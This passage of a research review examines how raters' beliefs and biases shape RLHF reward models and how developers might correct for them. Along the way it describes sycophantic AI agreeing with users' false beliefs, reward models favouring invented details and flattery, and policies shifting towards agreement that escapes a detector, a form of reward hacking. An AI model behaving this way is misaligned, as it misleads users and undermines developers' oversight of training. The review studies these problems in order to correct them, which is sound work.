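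Debates raised accuracy from 64% to 71% among mainstream judges and from 62% to 69% among sceptics. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among mainstream judges but rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics. Mainstream judges therefore ended 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The gap for sceptics was 4.7 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

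Sceptics were hardly less accurate than mainstream judges to begin with, so a person's general view of COVID-19 says little about whether they were wrong about a particular claim. To see whether debate helped people who were wrong, it is better to follow their individual verdicts. The published figures imply the following:

| Judges | Wrong verdicts corrected, debate | Wrong verdicts corrected, single adviser | Right verdicts lost, debate | Right verdicts lost, single adviser |
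|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 43% | 42% | 13% | 36% |
| Sceptical | 46% | 49% | 17% | 25% |

Hearing both sides in a debate led nearly half of the people who started out wrong to change to the right verdict. A single adviser corrected them about as often, even though it argued for the truth only about half the time. Debate did better overall because it protected people who were already right. A lone adviser arguing for the wrong side talked them out of a correct verdict about half the time, whereas in a debate someone always answered the false argument.

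The averages for the single adviser combine two different situations. When the adviser correctly argued against a judge's mistaken verdict, 75% of the judges changed their minds. When it argued for the mistake, as a sycophantic chatbot would, only 19% did. A mistaken judge therefore does better with a debate than with an adviser who agrees with them, but best with an adviser who corrects them. Ensuring that correction requires already knowing the answer, so debate may be more practical. The experiment had no group that judged the claims twice without AI, so some judges may have changed their minds simply because they thought again.

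Debate was least effective against confident mistakes. It corrected 62% of the wrong verdicts people held with low confidence, but only 33% of those they held strongly. The single adviser corrected 42% of the strongly held ones, though the difference from debate could be due to chance. A rater who has believed the brain myth since school would probably hold it strongly, and Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that most such raters would still choose the myth after hearing both sides.

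## The opinions reward models favour, and where those opinions come from

If raters keep choosing responses that express a belief they hold strongly, a reward model trained on their choices should score that belief highly. Researchers have tested for this by comparing the scores that reward models give to statements of opinion, and have found several consistent slants. Showing that the raters caused these slants is much harder, because a reward model also depends on the language model it was built from and on how the responses were written.

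### Comparing reward scores with survey answers

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven public reward models with people's answers to opinion surveys. The main source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, with separate results for 60 groups defined by age, income, religion, party and other traits.

Elle gave each reward model a question with each possible answer in turn, then converted the scores into shares:

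share of an answer = e^(its reward) / (sum of e^(reward) over all the answers)

Three answers with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 would get shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. A group's alignment with the model is 1 minus the distance between these shares and the distribution of the group's own answers, with distance measured as a fraction of the largest possible distance. Alignment runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

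Alignment with people in general depended mostly on the model. Elle also turned PRISM, the dataset that links ratings to a survey of the raters, into multiple-choice questions. On these, alignment with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

The order of the groups was more stable. On OpinionQA, any two models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for supporters of different parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political ideologies ranked low. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not reliably bring its scores closer to that group's opinions.

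Elle did not examine the people whose comparisons trained these models. Several developers trained the models on different data, so an unusual group of raters at one company can't explain a ranking that most of the models share. The ranking could come from a belief common among raters everywhere or from similar pretraining text.

The measure may also contribute. Suppose a reward model gives both answers to a question the same score, so that each gets a share of 50%. A group that splits 55 to 45 then has an alignment of 0.95, and a group that splits 90 to 10 has an alignment of 0.60. A model with no opinion would therefore appear more aligned with divided groups than with united ones. People with extreme ideologies probably answer more alike than most, which would put them near the bottom of the alignment ranking for every model that scores answers about equally.

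### A political slant without preference raters

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, measured political slant more directly. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and similar in style and length. All three public reward models they tested gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score.

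Two of the three appear to be among the seven that Elle tested. The findings don't strictly conflict, since one concerns average scores for political statements and the other concerns the spread of answers across a survey. But a developer who read only one of the papers could get quite a different idea of whose opinions the models favour from a developer who read only the other.

To test whether the political slant would appear without left-leaning raters, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three existing collections of facts and questions, plus 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by AI models. The data included no human preference ratings, and the researchers removed the little political content they found. Left-leaning statements still scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset.

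Adding the published regression coefficients gives the slant on particular topics. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so readers can compare only the signs and the order within each column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
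| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

A reward for truth could reasonably favour one side on climate change, because the statements may include false claims. That explanation works less well for unions. On the death penalty, the truthfulness models and the other reward models lean in opposite directions, so whatever caused the lean in the truthfulness models can't fully explain the lean in the others.

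Fulay and colleagues checked whether the slant came from wording, as it might if false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more negations. A simple model that counted short word sequences reproduced the slant on the AI-written facts but not clearly on the other datasets. They did not determine the cause. Their experiment shows that a political slant can arise without preference raters, but not how much of the slant in the preference-trained models has the same origin. They also cite earlier work in which language models leaned further right before fine-tuning than after it, so something in the later stages of training seems to move models left.

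### The same raters and a different starting model

Both kinds of reward model get some of their opinions from the language model their training starts with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this influence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, keeping the raters the same.

They started from an odd result in their earlier work. They had given reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. A model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

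The new study used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with either agency (success, ability, freedom) or communion (love, family, friendship). Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, and communion words lower. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The researchers found the same split in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models, before any preference training.

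They then trained their own reward models from the two starting points, with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Another team's pair of models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserves more of the starting model.

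Differences in raters' beliefs can't explain a difference between two models trained on the same raters' choices. But the experiment is also evidence that those choices matter, because training on them brought the two models' scores closer together. It raised the Gemma model's scores for agency words and the Llama model's scores for communion words. In the earlier work, the choice of starting model accounted for just over a quarter of the variation in how reward models ranked words, so the comparisons and the training method could account for much of the rest.

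The study examined broad values rather than politics or facts, so it doesn't show whether pretraining text leads a reward model to favour the brain myth. Common misconceptions in that text probably have some effect on the model, though.

### Preferences that people do not share

Reward models can also favour features that people don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, more jargon-heavy, more sycophantic or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the reward models' choices.

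Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, where it exceeded 50%.

These reward models may have exaggerated a mild preference among their own raters instead of inventing a new one. In a sample of the comparisons used for training, when only one response contained jargon, raters preferred it 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. The −0.12 comes from new judges looking at rewritten responses, so it doesn't establish that the original raters disliked what the models favoured. A slant is therefore harder to trace to its source, because a strong slant in the reward need not mean a strong one among the raters.

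The average also obscures the results on sycophancy, which are the most relevant here. People chose the more sycophantic response about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. Yet the two disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs, compared with about 50% if both had chosen at random. Reward models therefore came close to the overall human rate without learning much about when people want agreement. The general-purpose AI models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges were further from the human rate, choosing the sycophantic response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. This matters where such models supply the comparisons in place of human raters.

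Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used AI models to propose and test possible biases in Skywork-V2-8B, a newer reward model that ranked first at the time on a public test of reward models. Skywork-V2-8B often gave a response a higher score when the words had three spaces between them, a preference that no rater's beliefs about the world could explain.

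Wang and colleagues also asked about events that had never happened. Adding specific invented details to a response raised its reward by 2.52 on average, which under the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to a 93% chance of being preferred over the original. An AI judge preferred the version with these details only 16% of the time. Human error is a plausible cause here, because raters who couldn't check such details may have favoured responses that sounded well informed when they labelled the training data. The study had no human judges, so it could not test this.

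### Mistakes that need no prior belief

People do seem to make that kind of mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers look for errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. Few raters have firm beliefs about the specifications of a product they have never seen.

Hidden instructions made some responses authoritative and others cautious. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves for each type of error. Crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially when the writing was assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious responses.

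Separate groups of workers rated assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. Better responses may sound more confident, so this figure alone doesn't prove a bias. The missed errors are stronger evidence of one. In another part of the study, factual errors had little weight in workers' overall scores, while refusing to answer had the most.

A preference for confident wording could slant labels towards a false belief even when raters have no opinion on it. Suppose the response with the brain exercises is worded confidently and the correction cautiously. A rater who has never heard of the myth may trust the first because it sounds surer, and so give the same label as a believer. If models usually state misconceptions confidently and correct them cautiously, labels from a pool of such raters would create a positive reward gap.

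How often this happens in real preference data is unclear. Cheng and colleagues found that preferred responses in several datasets hedged slightly more than rejected ones, the opposite of what we would expect if evaluators strongly preferred assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues didn't measure what their workers already believed, so their experiment can't rule out some influence from those beliefs. It does show that developers would have to control for tone before attributing a slant to evaluators' beliefs.

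### Training on raters with opposed beliefs

None of these experiments varied what the raters believed, so none of them can measure how much of any reward model's slant comes from confirmation bias. The share could be substantial for some topics and zero for others. The evidence does show that a reward model's opinions can't be read as a record of its raters' opinions.

Researchers could directly test whether a reward model's opinions come from its raters by recruiting two groups with opposed beliefs, having both label the same pairs of responses, and training a separate reward model on each group's labels. If the responses, starting model and training settings were identical, a consistent difference between the reward models would have to come from the raters.

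In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five responses from a pool of 1,761. The responses answered prompts about gender, and people rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Conservatives had about 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness.

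The researchers turned equal numbers of liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness into comparisons. They used direct preference optimisation to train two versions of each of seven language models, one on each set. An AI grader then scored the models' responses for emotional awareness on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010), but the two groups of models did not differ significantly in toxicity. In a similar comparison, models trained on women's ratings of toxicity scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

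Labels from politically opposed groups can produce measurably different models, even when the groups judge responses from the same pool. The direction of the difference makes sense if conservatives accepted some responses as emotionally aware that liberals did not, which would have taught the model a looser standard. But the difference was small. On toxicity, replacing a majority vote with every individual rating changed the result by 0.084, more than twice as much as switching between men's and women's ratings.

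The experiment had no separate reward models, and it differs from the direct test in several other ways. The sample included only 208 conservatives, who would have supplied about 1,040 ratings of each quality. If each group's ratings were spread at random over the pool, fewer than half of the responses rated by one group would also have been rated by the other, so some of the difference could come from the responses each group rated. The experiment also measured the models' tone rather than which claims they endorse.

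The results also don't show that people favoured responses that matched their own views. The researchers had produced some of the responses by telling a model to answer as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy, and others by telling it to promote equality. Conservatives may have rated the first kind as more emotionally aware than liberals did, which would be a preference for their own views, or they may have rated every response more generously. The published comparison of the groups averages over these instructions, so it doesn't show which happened. Ali and colleagues have released their data, which might let someone check.

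A fuller version would use factual claims with known answers and prompts that take no side, so that sympathy with the user can't influence the choice. It would also need carefully chosen responses. If both responses correct the brain myth, believers and sceptics have nothing to disagree about, and the two reward models may look alike for that reason alone. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper behind the Community Alignment dataset, cites decades of survey research in which the options offered strongly affected what researchers concluded about people's preferences.

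Using two starting models would show how the influence of raters compares with that of pretraining. In the earlier mathematical example, raters who believed the myth produced a reward gap of 1.39 and the others one of −0.85. If one starting model adds 0.2 to every gap and the other subtracts 0.2, the four reward models would have these gaps:

| Starting model | Labels from believers | Labels from non-believers |
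|---|---|---|
| A | 1.59 | −0.65 |
| B | 1.19 | −1.05 |

Changing the raters moves the gap by about 2.2 in this example, and changing the starting model moves it by 0.4. In real results, the starting model could easily matter more. The researchers should also split one group of raters at random and train a reward model on each half, to measure how much two models differ by chance when they are trained on different people's labels.

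Even a large difference between the columns would not prove confirmation bias in the strict sense, since believers may be labelling in good faith. Researchers could test whether believers also apply a double standard by having both groups label the same pairs again, this time for how neutrally each response is worded. As in the crowd-work experiments, believing a claim is no reason to call its wording neutral. If reward models trained on the two groups' new labels still scored the myth differently, good-faith disagreement about the facts could not explain the difference.

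## Correcting for biased comparisons in training

Asking raters to consider the opposite, or letting them hear a debate, may improve a judgment before it becomes a label. A developer who has already collected the comparisons can instead give suspect ones less weight, adjust the reward, exclude some raters, or replace the raters with an AI judge. Each method needs information about which judgments were wrong, and how well the method works depends largely on the source of that information.

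### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats every comparison as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a version with an extra number, the rationality parameter κ:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κd)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

At κ = 1 this is the ordinary model. At κ = 0 the choice is a coin toss whatever the rewards are, so the reward model learns nothing from it. (The paper writes this parameter as β, which has nothing to do with the optimisation pressure β.)

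Developers usually give κ one value for the whole dataset. Horter and colleagues set it separately for each comparison. An AI judge sees the prompt, the responses and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

κ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which κ falls to one half, and k controls how sharply κ falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a comparison with D = 0.1 gets κ = 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets κ = 0.02.

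When the two rewards start out equal, a comparison pushes them apart with strength κ/2. This is 0.49 for the trusted comparison and 0.009 for the suspect one, so the suspect comparison has about 1/55 of the effect.

Suppose three out of four raters prefer the exercises for the unused ninety percent of the brain to the response that corrects the myth. If training finds the best-fitting rewards, and the starting model accepts the myth 30% of the time, the judge's scores have these effects:

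| AI judge | κ when the rater chose the exercises | κ when the rater chose the correction | Reward gap | Agreement at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | +1.10 | 56% |
| Suspects both choices equally (D = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2.20 | 79% |
| Suspects those who chose the myth | 0.02 | 0.98 | −3.60 | 1% |
| Suspects those who chose the truth | 0.98 | 0.02 | +5.84 | 99% |

In the second row, lowering κ for everyone makes the gap larger, because a response that wins 75% of the time among unreliable raters must be much better than the other response. A correction helps only if it treats the two choices differently, and one that does so in the wrong direction is worse than no correction.

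### What the experiment found

Horter and colleagues built their training comparisons without human raters. They took questions written to expose cognitive biases and paired the correct answer to each with the answer a biased person would give. By default, three comparisons favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the correct answer.

One question set, BRU, has 205 items on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy. The other, CogBias, supplied 29,000 items on 29 biases. For each set, the researchers trained a reward model on the simulated comparisons and then used it to train a small language model, Mistral-7B.

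On CogBias, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training. Training with κ fixed at 1 reduced that to about 2%, while varying κ with the judge's suspicion raised it to 67.6%. Random values and fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, as expected from the second row of the table. With five biased comparisons for every correct one, varying κ with suspicion still resulted in 53.5% correct answers.

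On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with roughly 10% with a fixed κ. But the test had only 21 questions, and the method's 8.3-point gain over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

The judge has to assess the choice as well as the topic. When κ depended only on how likely a question was to provoke bias, accuracy on BRU was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed κ. A method that discounts every answer to a bias-prone question also discounts the useful labels from people who avoided the bias.

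The judge also needed some correct answers. For CogBias, the researchers used a small AI model as the judge and gave it 20 labelled examples of each bias, so that they could reverse its scores for the kinds of bias it tended to get backwards. After this correction, the judge gave the biased response the higher score in 82.2% of pairs. The researchers chose k = 30 and θ = 0.40 because these values best separated correct from biased choices on a further set of questions. With these values, κ drops almost like a switch, from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5.

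The gains closely followed the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the trained model improved by over 80 points compared with a fixed κ. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the model improved by at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that even these near-random judgments did no harm, but accuracy with a fixed κ was already close to zero, so it could hardly have fallen further.

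### Whether this covers confirmation bias

CogBias includes confirmation bias, which BRU does not. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset to test how language models make management decisions. In the confirmation-bias test, the model reads a proposal and a list of arguments against it, then judges how many of the arguments are relevant. One version tells the model that it has not yet decided on the proposal, and the other that it already has. A model shows confirmation bias if it dismisses more of the arguments when told that it has already decided.

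This is confirmation bias, but not the form that matters most for preference data. Here the question states the earlier decision, so a judge can see what might have biased the answer, whereas a preference comparison doesn't show that the rater has believed the brain myth since school.

A judge with accurate information about the brain could still detect that the rater chose a false response. It could not determine whether the rater was misinformed, careless or sympathetic to the user, though ratings given for any of these reasons may deserve less weight if the aim is accuracy. But D is then little more than the judge's assessment that the rater was wrong, and a developer with a judge that reliable could use it to pick the more accurate response directly. When the judge is wrong and the rater is right, as when a doctor rejects a fluent answer because the dose is wrong, the method gives the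 correct rating less weight.

The researchers also tested the CogBias-trained model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, to check for side effects. They found none, as its score changed by half a point, which was not significant. There was also no sign that learning to avoid reasoning errors makes a model better at rejecting popular myths, though the training data contained no such myths.

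Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI system overrules what people say they prefer. They reply that they intervene only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for the gambler's fallacy, where probability theory gives the correct answer, but a weaker one for politics or a quarrel between friends.

### A penalty on agreement

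Shapira and colleagues leave the comparisons alone and change the reward that comes out of them. On prompts that state a false belief, Shapira and colleagues replace the reward r with

corrected reward = r − λA

where A is again 1 for agreement and 0 for correction. The size of the penalty comes from the average multipliers of agreeing and correcting responses, m₁ and m₀, in their account of how training reweights a model:

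λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

If ordinary training would have reduced agreement, λ is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the penalty holds agreement exactly at the starting model's level. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't exceed this level, theirs is closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. The penalty therefore changes the rest of what the model learned from the reward as little as possible.

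In the earlier example, where every agreeing response had a reward of 0.405 and every correction 0, m₁ is 1.5 and m₀ is 1 at β = 1. The penalty is therefore ln 1.5 = 0.405, which keeps agreement at 30% instead of letting it rise to 39%.

The guarantee limits how often the model agrees, but not how persuasively. In the other earlier example, 5% of agreeing responses were unusually charming and had a reward of 5. The penalty at β = 1 is 1.12, which again holds agreement at 30%. But it lowers the reward of all agreeing responses by the same amount, so the charming ones still displace the dull ones, growing from 1.5% of all responses to about 27%.

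The limit also doesn't correct a tendency the starting model already has. SmolLM3 sided with users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training, and a penalty that prevents any increase would let it continue at that rate.

To apply the penalty, a developer must know which prompts state a false belief, because penalizing agreement with true beliefs would teach the model to resist users who are right. The developer also needs a way to detect agreement in every response the policy writes during training, which is hard when the agreement is only implied. For example, a response could offer five exercises for "unlocking mental potential" without saying that most of the brain goes unused.

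Training can exploit the cases that a detector misses. If the detector misses a quarter of the agreeing responses in the simpler example and the penalty stays at 0.405, agreement rises from 33% at β = 1 to 41% at β = 3 and 87% at β = 10, because the policy shifts towards the kind of agreement that escapes the penalty. Shapira and colleagues warn of this problem.

They did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier evidence that the general approach works. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activations. Subtracting the probe's score from the reward made several open language models less sycophantic. This method doesn't calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, and nobody appears to have measured how much doing so would improve the results.

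Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe using a single λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This only keeps the average sycophancy across those prompts from rising, so a model could still become more sycophantic about vaccines if it became less so about the brain.

### Removing inconsistent raters

A simpler approach is to find unreliable raters and drop their labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, look for raters who contradict themselves, reasoning that someone with a genuine preference should give similar answers to the same question.

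Many raters are inconsistent. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a routine greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings for prompts, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

Such contradictions can skew ratings as well as add random error. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for all of that figure.

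The result shows that filtering can change a dataset substantially, but not that the changes improve it. PluriHarms has no correct answers to check the new verdicts against, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would lead to better reward models.

Confirmation bias can easily pass a consistency check. Someone who firmly believes the brain myth will probably choose the exercises today and again next month. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" in the instructions to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable, even if the developer meant something else.

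Filtering out inconsistent raters could even strengthen a false belief. Suppose that, out of 100 raters, 40 believe the myth and always choose the exercises, while 35 know better and always choose the correction. The other 25 are unsure, and the evidence in the correction persuades them 70% of the time. The exercises then win 47.5% of comparisons, for a reward gap of −0.10. The filter removes the unsure raters because they contradict themselves from one occasion to the next, but they are also the only raters whose choices depend on the evidence. Without them, the exercises win 53% of comparisons and the gap becomes +0.13.

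Checking raters against one another has the opposite weakness, because it can catch an eccentric belief but not a common one. If 70% of raters believe the myth, the 30% who choose the correction look careless. A developer who drops the raters who dissent most often will lose correct labels first. Gemalmaz and Yin's algorithm for crowd labels handles dissent better, but only when the workers' views differ.

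Making raters more independent would not remove an error they share either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat correlation between raters, which makes each additional label less informative, as a separate problem.

### Whether AI judges avoid the problem

An AI judge learned from text written by people, including some who were taught the brain myth at school. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models for 30 biases and found evidence of each bias in at least some of the models. A judge's instructions can also lead it to reward agreement, even when nobody intended that.

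Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of such instructions. They chose 20 values that sound desirable, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

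For each value, the researchers also had a rubric that put the opposite quality first. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, for each of the 40 rubrics, using an AI judge to apply the rubric. After 1,000 training steps, they measured how often each copy failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged.

| Rubrics used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
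|---|---|
| Stressing the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Stressing the opposite | 36.93% |

The difference between the paired rubrics averaged 2.95 percentage points and had the same sign for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It also grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, so it might have kept growing with longer training.

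These averages overstate what an ordinary developer should expect. The researchers searched for values likely to favour sycophancy, and when they picked 20 values at random, some of the differences went the other way. Stressing the value produced an increase of only about 2 points over a neutral rubric. The experiment also used just one small model.

It still shows that removing human raters does not remove the pressure to agree. A developer can at least read a rubric and delete the line about contentious corrections. That won't fix biases from the judge's own training, such as the preference for sycophantic responses that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in general-purpose AI judges.

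### Telling a bias from a preference

All these corrections assume that a developer can tell a rater's mistakes from the rater's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to do this.

We can model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would lead to those same actions. For example, a person who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is perfectly incompetent at getting it.

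The Bradley–Terry model with κ is a small example of the same difficulty. If raters choose the exercises 69% of the time, the comparisons establish only that κ × d = 0.81. The exercises could be better by 0.81 (κ = 1) or by 1.62 (κ = 0.5). The correction could also be better by 0.81, with raters tending to choose the worse response (κ = −1). All three possibilities fit the data equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not settle such questions. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The shortest explanations include that a person wants nothing and merely acts as they do, and that a person wants precisely whatever they do. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length. A realistic account of human biases needs much more detail,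 so a preference for simplicity counts against it. An observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour.

For factual questions, developers can often supply a standard. If the instructions ask for the more accurate response, developers can fairly assume that raters are trying to choose it, so choosing the myth is a mistake. The objection is stronger where no such standard exists. A user who votes for a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel may be misjudging the quarrel, or may simply want support. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that a bias can hide. That may be reasonable, but the comparisons can't confirm it.

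A bias need not be an obstacle once a developer has a good model of it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and had a program infer their goals from their behaviour. When the program had a correct model of the bias, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person. In one example, a rational driver merges the same way whether or not they like high speeds, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed reveals this preference by starting to overtake.

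In the same simulations, treating a systematic bias as random error, as ordinary reward modelling does, sometimes led the program to worse conclusions than ignoring the behaviour altogether. A model with the right kind of bias, but only a rough estimate of its strength, often gave much better results than one that assumed random error.

This does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers gave the program an assumption that cannot be learned from behaviour. They also did not simulate confirmation bias. But the finding about rough estimates can carry over to a shared misconception. In the earlier example of raters who were 90% sure of the brain myth, the exercises had a reward advantage of 0.81, made up of 2.20 from the raters' prior belief and −1.39 from the evidence. A developer who knew how sure the raters had been could subtract the 2.20. One who wrongly thought they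 were only 80% sure would subtract 1.39 and get −0.58, which is inaccurate but still favours the correction. The result favours the correction as long as the developer's estimate is above 69%. At an estimate of 60%, the result is +0.41, which still favours the myth.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach for people who misjudge what an AI system has done, such as an evaluator who praises a robot whose hand is only in front of a ball. The paper acknowledges that nobody can model an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so it looks for models broad enough to include every reward and every pattern of feedback that the true beliefs would allow. The work is theoretical, and broader models leave more possibilities open.

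For the brain myth, a developer could get the estimate by asking raters what they believe before they see any responses, but would still need an outside source to determine which beliefs to subtract.
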